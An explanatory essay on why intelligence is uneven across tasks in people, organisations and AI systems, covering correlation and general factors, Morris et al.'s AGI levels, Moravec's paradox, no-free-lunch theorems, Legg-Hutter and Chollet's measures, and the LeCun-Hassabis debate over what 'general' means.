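# Why intelligence is uneven across tasks: people, organisations and narrow AI systems

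## What it means for intelligence to be uneven

Intelligence is uneven when a person, an organisation or a machine does some kinds of work much better than others. According to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, describes a leading AI model that solved graduate-level physics questions but read a clock with hands correctly only about half the time. An organisation can also be uneven. The Los Alamos laboratory brought together some of the best physicists alive to work on the atomic bomb, but it relied on plants in Tennessee and Washington for uranium and plutonium. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a historian's calculation that those plants accounted for 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget of almost $2 billion,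 and Los Alamos for 4 percent.

The two cases differ somewhat. Los Alamos was never meant to be a factory, so its history reflects a division of labour, whereas the model's makers presumably wanted it to read clocks. Still, people draw conclusions from both kinds of case, some much broader than others. Some hold that general intelligence does not exist and that every mind is a bundle of separate skills. Others hold only that everyone is better at some things than at others, which is hard to deny. People can easily move from the narrower claim to the broader one without new evidence.

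### Terms

"System" here covers people, organisations and machines. A task is a piece of work with a standard for success, such as winning a chess game or reading a clock. A domain is a group of tasks that draw on much the same knowledge and methods. For example, adding fractions and solving equations both belong to school mathematics. The boundaries between domains are a matter of judgement, and some disputes about unevenness are really about how narrowly to define domains.

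Skill is how well a system performs a given task now, regardless of how it acquired the ability. Transfer is improvement on one task that results from learning another, as when a Spanish speaker learns more Italian in a month than someone new to both languages. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do, or learn to do, at a stated level. The level must be stated because breadth and depth can vary independently. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks), reports a proposal to measure the two separately. The proposal uses "generality" for the spread of tasks an agent can solve and "capability" for how difficult a task it can manage on average.

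Having a skill is different from being able to acquire one. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any accountant but cannot learn to do anything else, while a seven-year-old who multiplies badly can learn to read a clock, play the violin and speak Portuguese. François Chollet, an AI researcher whose definition of intelligence rests on this difference, said in 2026 that AI has "a lot of different skills" and no general intelligence, according to The Indian Express. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. Test scores measure skill, and they are evidence about learning only if some of the tasks are new to the system.

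### Three claims

The claim that intelligence is uneven can mean three things. The weakest version is that every system does some tasks better than others. A stronger version is that strength in one domain is a poor predictor of strength in another. The strongest is that no intelligence is general. Each version needs its own evidence, and a single failure on an easy task, such as misreading a clock, supports only the weakest.

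A capability profile is a system's scores in each domain, and a system with a flat profile would refute the weak claim. Such a system hardly seems possible on raw scores, because almost anyone can play noughts and crosses, while no person or machine can read the world's undeciphered scripts. The claim is more interesting when scores are measured relative to people. A machine that matched the 70th percentile of skilled adults at every task would be a counterexample, and one can at least imagine building it. A single overall score cannot show whether a profile is flat. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of an agent's expected performance across all computable tasks, and notes that two agents with similar scores below the maximum may have very different profiles.

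Testing the middle claim requires many systems. If someone examined a hundred of them in law, chess and navigation, and the best at law were also near the top in chess and navigation, the claim would be false of those hundred. Strong transfer would also count against it, because if training in chess reliably improved legal work, strength in chess would be a guide to potential in law. Since the claim concerns a population, it can be true of machines and false of people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell holds roughly this position. In people, one kind of skill can often predict ability at similar skills, whereas in AI it does not, according to a summary of Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*. This is a severe criticism of AI because she compares neighbouring skills, and a failure to predict across distant domains would be much less surprising.

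The strong claim, that no intelligence is general, depends on what "general" means. If it means "able to do every possible task", probably no finite system qualifies, and the question is more mathematical than empirical. If it means "able to do, or learn, the range of things that people do", a single system with that range refutes the claim, and an ordinary person seems to be one. Morris and colleagues hold that individual people are generally intelligent even though they perform inconsistently across tasks. They also discuss a bolder argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, that the language models of 2023 were already general because they could handle many topics, languages and kinds of task, and could learn some tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues reply that generality requires reliable performance as well as breadth, so mathematics is not yet within the range of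 a model that can attempt it but often gets it wrong.

### Correlation and the general factor

Correlation measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group. For each member of the group, take the distance of its score on task one from the group's average on that task. Do the same for task two, and multiply the two distances. A member that is above average on both tasks, or below average on both, gives a positive product; a member that is above on one and below on the other gives a negative product. The correlation is the sum of the products, scaled so that it always lies between −1 and +1:

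r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a member's scores on the two tasks, and x̄ and ȳ are the group's averages. A value of +1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, so either score determines the other. A value near 0 means a straight line is little or no help in predicting one score from the other.

With many tests there are many pairs, and a researcher can work out the correlation for each. Where nearly all of the correlations are positive, one number for each member of the group often accounts for much of the shared variation in the scores. That number is the general factor. In its simplest form the model behind it is:

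score = average for the test + (loading × general factor) + remainder

The loading is how strongly scores on that test depend on the factor, and the remainder is what is peculiar to the test and the occasion. A large general factor is evidence against the middle claim, at least for the group and tests in question. It is not enough to identify the cause of the pattern, which could be a single underlying ability, many small abilities that different tests share, or good schooling that lifts every subject at once. The factor also describes differences between members, so it would have no variation to account for in a group whose members were all equally able.

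### Whether scores rise together and whether they are level

Correlation measures whether systems that are good at one task tend to be good at another, but not whether any one system is equally good at both. For example, suppose three AI systems take two tests on which people average 50.

| System | Task one | Task two | Task one against people | Task two against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | +10 | −40 |
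| B | 75 | 20 | +25 | −30 |
| C | 90 | 30 | +40 | −20 |

The group averages 75 on task one and 20 on task two. The distances from those averages are −15, 0 and +15 on task one, and −10, 0 and +10 on task two. The products of the paired distances add up to 300, and the scaling term, √(450 × 200), is also 300, so the correlation is exactly +1. The systems rank in the same order on both tasks, yet every system scores above people on task one and below them on task two. The gap between a system's two scores, in raw points, also widens as the systems get better, from 50 for A to 60 for C.

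The general factor also fits these systems perfectly. If A, B and C have factors of −1, 0 and +1, each score on task one is 75 plus 15 times the factor, and each score on task two is 20 plus 10 times the factor. Most of the unevenness comes from the 55-point gap between the two averages, 75 and 20. The unequal loadings, 15 and 10, change that gap by only 5 points either way, to 50 for A and 60 for C. Neither the factor nor the correlation depends on these averages or on the human average of 50. Adding ten points to every score on task two would leave the correlation at +1.

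Systems can also be nearly level across two tasks when their scores on those tasks are negatively correlated. If three systems score 50 and 52, 51 and 50, and 52 and 51, each is nearly level, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.5, because the systems differ so little that a point or two decides their ranking.

The invented systems A, B and C are therefore evidence for the weak claim and against the middle one. Which measure matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing among the three should look at the correlation, since the best system for task one is also the best for task two. But the levels matter more when deciding whether to use a machine for task two at all, and they favour keeping an average person on the job rather than using even C.

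Whether abilities look uneven always depends on the yardstick. The makers of intelligence tests usually rescale each part so that the average person gets the same score on all of them. The average person therefore has a flat profile by construction, although real individuals do not. Machines' scores are not adjusted in this way. If the yardstick were the average computer, people would look very uneven, because they are very bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads but very good at drawing boxes around the cats in a photograph. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) contrasts these two tasks. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s.

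### Performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort AI systems by depth and breadth. They call depth "performance" and define it as how well a system does a given task compared with people. From the "Competent" level upwards, they compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare its English prose only with that of literate, fluent writers. They divide breadth into two columns, narrow and general. Narrow systems are built for one task or a small family of tasks. General systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table gives their examples, with the general column as of September 2023.

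| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none |
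| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's leading scientists can. AlphaZero plays board games, and Stockfish plays chess. All three are in the bottom row, which shows that a system can reach the highest level of performance with almost no breadth. In 2023 the general column stopped at the first level, so the broadest systems were far from the best at any of these tasks.

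Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. By that rule, the language models of 2023 were "Emerging", even though they were "Competent" at short essays and simple programs. Mathematics was among their listed weaknesses. Less than two years later, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Indian Express. The relative strengths of AI systems can therefore change along with their overall level, and a particular weakness is poor evidence of a permanent limit. Morris and colleagues recommend that a model's documentation set out its mixture of levels, which a single label conceals.

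A system can also be uneven within a single cell of the table. DALL-E 2 rates as an expert narrow system because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but it produced illegible lettering and hands with the wrong number of fingers. Dividing picture-making into narrower tasks shows that the system is expert at some and incompetent at others.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, build on this scheme but replace its two columns. They object that "narrow or general" treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question (summarised in *Defining AI Agents*, 2026), and they propose five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how diverse those tasks are. The objection is fair, but even with finer levels it is still hard to decide which tasks to count. Morris and colleagues leave that open. They expect that a general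 system would need to succeed at a very high share of the tasks on any future test, probably less than 100 percent, but they decline to name a figure.

### The words people have used

People often use "narrow AI" and "weak AI" as synonyms. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, gives a typical definition of narrow AI as a system for a specific task or family of tasks, which excels in its domain but lacks general intelligence and cannot transfer what it has learnt. "Weak" is the more confusing term because the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. A machine could be extremely broad and still not be "strong" in his sense.

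In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those abilities so much that people use them without conscious effort and assume they are simple. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people still do it badly and with effort, and wrongly conclude that the tasks themselves are hard. On this account, the longer a skill has been evolving, the harder it should be for engineers to copy.

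The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes nearly all of this. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that the apparent pattern comes from the choice of tasks. He says researchers ignore countless tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is, because they find them dull. Most researchers also avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, because they seem hopeless. That leaves tasks such as football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for machines. Anyone who looks only at these tasks will see a strong negative relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI.

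Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Vision is one of the oldest skills, yet machine vision improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s and hardware that had only just become available to run them. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in closed settings with complete rules and failed outside them. Narayanan suspects that the important distinction is between closed and open domains, regardless of a skill's evolutionary age.

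His argument about sampling is convincing against the slogan that hard things are easy for machines and easy things are hard. It is less effective against Erdil's milder statement that difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with difficulty for AI, although any figure for that correlation would also depend on which tasks were chosen. Some tasks are hard for people and easy for AI, and others are the reverse, which is all that unevenness against a human yardstick requires. The paradox does not bear directly on the middle claim, because it compares tasks with one another, while the middle claim compares systems.

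The term "jagged" came into use in September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and their co-authors described a "jagged technological frontier" in a paper on an experiment with management consultants: AI does some tasks easily, while others that look about as difficult are beyond it. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage. His examples included a model that solved complex mathematical problems but could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, reconstructed the exchange for the American Dialect Society's mailing list and thinks the earlier phrase probably inspired the later one. Jaggedness has since come to mean the unevenness of an AI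 system's abilities compared with people's.

Karpathy added a contrast with human beings, in whom, he wrote, "a lot of knowledge and problem solving capabilities are all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. This confuses unevenness with a lack of correlation. His examples show that a model's levels of ability are uneven by human standards, but his remark about people concerns correlation, and systems A, B and C have both. Growing up also produces a special kind of correlation, since a ten-year-old is better at almost everything than she was at five. Successive language models have improved at many things together too, so improvement over time cannot by itself distinguish people from models as Karpathy intended.

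He did not consider the flaws fundamental. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, disagreed in 2025, saying that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" (quoted in the summary of Mitchell) and calling the problem very fundamental.

The examples of unevenness have changed since 2024. In November 2026 Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, described Anthropic's newest model as "almost" AGI, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He wrote that the remaining unevenness was no longer a matter of simple errors. Asked to recreate a famous literature course, the model first produced a website that was accurate but joyless. It also wrote a clever research paper that ran to 182 pages, because it met every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head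 Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint that a rival model from OpenAI solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Both are writers' opinions of new models, not measurements, and there is no agreed scale for taste, so these failures are much harder to score than a misread clock.

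## What theory says about specialists and generalists

People who hold that no intelligence is general often argue from mathematics, usually from the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published the version for learning from examples in 1996. A year later he and William Macready published a version for optimisation, the search for the best of many possible solutions.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

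Wolpert studied learners that see some inputs with their correct labels and then predict the labels of other inputs. He proved that if every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on the inputs they have not seen. With yes-or-no labels, that average is 50 percent, the same as random guessing. Similarly, in optimisation, all search methods, including random search, perform equally well on average over every possible problem.

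A small example shows why. Suppose there are three inputs, each labeled yes or no, so there are eight possible labelings. A learner sees the first two labels and predicts the third. One learner continues patterns, so after two matching labels it predicts the same label again. Another learner predicts the opposite label in that case. After two different labels, both predict yes.

| First two labels | Third label | Continuing learner | Contrary learner | Equal odds | Unequal odds |
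|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| yes, yes | no | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes, no | yes | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes, no | no | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, yes | yes | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, yes | no | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, no | yes | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, no | no | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Each learner guesses the last label correctly for four of the eight labelings, and no other rule would do better. Exactly two labelings fit any two labels a learner has seen, one ending in yes and the other in no. Any guess is right for one and wrong for the other, so if all eight labelings are equally likely, the learner is right 50 percent of the time.

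In the last column, the two constant labelings have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. The continuing learner is now right with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, or 67 percent, and the contrary learner with probability 4 × 1/12 = 1/3, or 33 percent. If constant labelings never occurred and the other six were equally likely, the two scores would swap. The learners differ in their inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations of its data to others. Which bias is better depends on which problems are likely.

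The theorem does prove a version of the weak claim. Every learner averages 50 percent accuracy over all labelings, so a learner that beats chance on some must fall below chance on others. Only something like a coin toss, with an expected accuracy of 50 percent on every labeling, performs equally well on all of them. But the theorem doesn't specify where a learner will do worse than chance, and in principle this could happen only on problems that nobody ever meets.

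*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also describes a version of the theorem from a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, which does not assume that all tasks are equally likely. In this version, for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly but another learner does perfectly, so no learner can be best at everything. The theorem only proves that such a task exists, and the task may be an artificial one built to defeat that particular learner.

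### Whether the theorems apply to real problems

François Chollet drew a much larger conclusion in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines would design ever more intelligent machines. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that a mind does not have to work in every possible world to count as general. Human brains do better than those of other primates in an extremely broad set of environments, including many they did not evolve to handle. People can function on the Moon because it resembles the Earth deeply enough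 for them to keep learning from experience. They would do badly in a universe whose future had no compact relation to its past, but ours is not like that. Yudkowsky also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considered the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to set limits on AI was "not a promising sign".

Yudkowsky was right about the logic, because the conclusion that all learners are equal holds only for an average that weights all possible tasks equally. Chollet later made much the same point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. He still thought people were highly specialised, but he now supported this mainly with evidence about what people can and cannot do.

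Goldblum and colleagues tried to measure how far real problems depart from a uniform draw. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no such program. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter. A uniform draw over labelings therefore nearly always yields noise, and Goldblum and colleagues proved that no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough set of such data.

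By contrast, when the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, the results were usually far shorter than the raw labels. They also took tables of data on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. Engineers designed these networks for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually related, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated. The networks still performed well, and a preference for simple solutions accounted for almost all of their success. Language models have a similar preference. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even untrained networks with random settings favoured simple sequences.

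If real problems tend to have simple structure, one learner that prefers simple explanations can do well on many of them. The continuing learner is a small example, since a constant labeling is the simplest kind. Even if some problems needed different learners, a program could choose among them automatically, and if it chose reliably, the whole system would perform like a generalist. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tested 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and picked the best, its measured accuracy would have a more than 99 percent chance of being within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy.

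The datasets behind this evidence are not a fair sample of the world's problems either, because researchers collect them expecting machines to learn from them. A problem with a short description can also still be hard. For example, a short program can generate the output of a good cipher, but nobody without the key can predict it. Goldblum and colleagues themselves warn that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input and so cannot carry out many simple algorithms.

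The no-free-lunch theorem establishes that a learner needs assumptions that suit the tasks people care about. The middle claim follows only if law, chess and navigation need different assumptions, which the theorem does not establish.

### Universal intelligence

The uniform average is useless for ranking learners because it gives noise as much weight as pattern. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a different average. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. In chess, for example, the actions are moves and the reward comes with a win. Nobody gives the agent the rules, so it has to work them out from what happens. Its score is:

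Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

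Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58, which nobody would call the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

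A specialist does badly on this scale. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score because it could only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, usually repeats that action, and picks at random one time in ten. They were unsure where people would rank, but thought they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain processes information from human sense organs. Nobody can calculate the exact scores to check, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

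The score also depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the "reference machine" that runs the program, because the length of the shortest program varies with it. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine alters complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A difference of ten bits hardly matters to the length of a million-bit program, but because the weights are powers of two, it can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

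Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the reference machine used to define it, although no computer could run it exactly. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's first action leads to no reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. For some other reference machine, the program for this environment is so short that it carries 99.9 percent of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as one likes to the highest possible.

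These machines are contrived, and the proof does not show that two sensible machines would disagree about a person and Deep Blue. But "sensible" is hard to define. An attempt in 2010 to find a natural machine failed. Requiring the machine to be easy to translate into a standard one does not solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, so even this ambitious attempt at an absolute scale depends on someone deciding which environments count as simple.

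### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet makes that choice openly. His 2019 definition begins with a scope, the set of tasks that the evaluator cares about, and measures how efficiently a system acquires skills within it. The formula, in the version for reaching a sufficient level of skill, is:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is how much the evaluator values reaching that level. The sum runs over every course of training C that gets the system there, each weighted by its probability p(C). P is the share of the solution the system had at the start, and E is the useful new information it took in during training. GD, or generalisation difficulty, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a good solution the system would still have to work out if it had its initial knowledge and the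 simplest program that handled the training examples perfectly.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty (GD) of 0.6, and both started with prior knowledge (P) of 0.1. If one needed experience (E) of 0.2 and the other 0.5, their ratios of GD to P + E are 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.6/0.6 = 1. The first system counts as twice as intelligent on this task, although both perform equally well. A chess program that starts with everything it needs has a GD near zero, so it scores near zero however well it plays. Chollet scores systems this way because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He says a program that only contains an engineer's solution is like the ink and paper of a written proof, because the intelligence was the engineer's.

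On this view, generality comes in degrees and is always relative to a range of tasks. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. If researchers tested many people on running, swimming and throwing, the results would correlate, and a general factor of fitness would emerge. Yet the fittest person alive could not survive unaided on Venus or at the bottom of the ocean. Chollet argues that the mind is limited in the same way. People can find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones with difficulty, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

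The analogy shows that "general" can refer either to a factor in how members of a group differ or to the range of tasks a whole species can do. A general factor describes only differences within a group, so it can exist even if the species is confined to a small part of the space of possible tasks. Positive correlations among human test scores are therefore consistent with Chollet's view and his examples of human blind spots. He also thinks it remarkable that people can play the piano and solve equations in linear algebra, since evolution did not select them for either. Human abilities are very broad relative to the tasks that shaped them, even though they are specialised relative to all conceivable tasks.

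His measure is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, because it also relies on the lengths of shortest programs. In practice he uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that need only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark like this may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. That is a fair worry about any definition that requires broad scope but has to rely on a narrow test.

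### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv argue that AI researchers should stop pursuing generality because people are specialists, limited resources favour specialists, and training on one task can interfere with learning an unrelated one. They consider Chollet's description of human intelligence as general "in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms.

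Their main evidence about people comes from chess. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human player ever, but ordinary computers play far better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards and that people are bad at it. They add that many animals can do things people cannot do well, such as navigating by echo.

Generality is about the range of tasks someone can do, so losing to a computer at chess does not make Carlsen a specialist, just as losing the 100 metres to a sprinter does not make a decathlete one. His losses would show that he was a specialist only if "general" meant "unbeatable at everything", which no definition of human-level intelligence requires. Echolocation is better evidence that people are specialists, because it is a gap in the range of human skills. But Goldfeder and colleagues also say that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved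 to address", which is hard to reconcile with people's ability to play chess, do linear algebra or fly an aeroplane. Either the evolved range is much wider than the tasks our ancestors faced, or people can adapt well outside it.

If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share shrinks towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. Goldfeder and colleagues support this argument with parallels from competition among firms and from ecology, where an organism with traits for several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them.

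The arithmetic assumes that tasks share nothing. Suppose each of ten tasks needs 8 units of common groundwork and 1 unit of work of its own. Ten separate specialists need 90 units, while one generalist that does the groundwork once needs 18. If the tasks have no groundwork in common, both approaches need 90. Goldblum and colleagues found shared structure in real data, which suggests that actual cases fall between these extremes, but does not show where. The limit of infinitely many tasks also matters little in practice, because nobody needs a machine to do infinitely many things.

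A more modest version of the argument still holds. With the same resources and data, the best possible specialist is at least as good at its own task as the best possible generalist, because it can copy whatever the generalist does for that task and use the remaining resources to improve. In practice the resources are rarely the same, because a company that expects to sell one system for a thousand uses can spend far more on it than any single use would justify. The best available system for many tasks may therefore be a general one, even if the principle is correct.

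The third part of the case is negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. A neural network learns by adjusting many numerical settings to reduce its errors. Two tasks may need opposite adjustments or compete for the network's limited capacity. In the simplest case, the network has one setting, w. Task A has an error of (w − 1)² and task B an error of (w + 1)². A network trained only on A would settle at w = 1, and one trained only on B at w = −1, each with no error. A network trained on both together would settle at w = 0, with an error of 1 on each task.

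That conflict disappears if the network has two settings and can tell which task it faces, because it can then use a different setting for each. Interference therefore depends on how much capacity the network has and how well it can tell its tasks apart. Learning one task can also help with another when the two share structure, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. Theory alone cannot determine whether the help or the interference is greater for a given pair of tasks, so experiments are needed.

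The paper makes another concession that weakens its conclusion. Some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network, and the paper presents this as evidence that specialisation wins. It even allows that a system for folding both proteins and laundry might match AlphaFold, the protein specialist, if it developed specialised parts. But its users would still have one system that did both jobs. The concession supports a view about how to build general systems, but does little to show that they are impossible.

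Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the difficulty of planning. Some classical planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, and a specialist can avoid the worst case by exploiting the structure of its domain. But a generalist that recognised the domain could exploit the same structure. As with no-free-lunch, a worst-case result gives little guidance about ordinary problems.

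### General or universal

LeCun had made the claim before the paper appeared, saying on a podcast in December 2025 that general intelligence did not exist and that people's apparent generality was "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

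Hassabis accepted part of the no-free-lunch argument, agreeing that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he held that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation, and he described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he was more impressed that people whose brains had evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

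Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they are not confusing the two ideas, because people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but consider the question irrelevant. They argue that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

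Each side has an argument that proves too much. Hassabis's criterion, being an approximate Turing machine, would make a blank laptop as general as a brain. With enough memory, the laptop could run any program, but out of the box it cannot learn law or chess. Running a program that somebody supplies is very different from finding that program. Hassabis's remark about chess and aeroplanes is better evidence, because it concerns things that people actually learnt to do with the time and memory they had.

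The counting argument on the other side has the opposite fault, because it makes every finite system almost equally specialised. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. The number of ways to label each of those sets yes or no is 2 to the power of 1,048,576, which has more than 315,000 digits. Any finite system, whether a person, Deep Blue or some future machine, can represent only a tiny fraction of these labelings. The argument therefore cannot be used to compare such systems, and it gives no reason to think that the missing labelings would ever be useful.

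Much of the dispute is about the meaning of "general", which is used in at least five senses. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). This is close to the usage LeCun objects to, since he thinks "general" is just a misleading label for "human-level".

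| Meaning of "general" | Source | Do people qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Beats chance on average over every possible problem | Chollet's 2017 essay | No, and nothing could |
| Does well across all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | Legg and Hutter, who call it "universal" | Unknown |
| Could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data | Hassabis, December 2025 | Approximately, in his view |
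| Has every cognitive capability that humans have | Hassabis, January 2026 | Humanity does, but no individual does |
| Learns efficiently across a stated range of tasks | Chollet's 2019 definition | Yes, if the range is human tasks |

The strong claim is true in the first row and false in the last. Goldfeder and colleagues answer the objection that they are arguing about semantics by saying that words matter when they define a whole field's goal, and that calling people general has led researchers to aim too narrowly at imitating people. This is a reasonable complaint about research priorities, but a misleading name for a goal isn't evidence that the goal is impossible.

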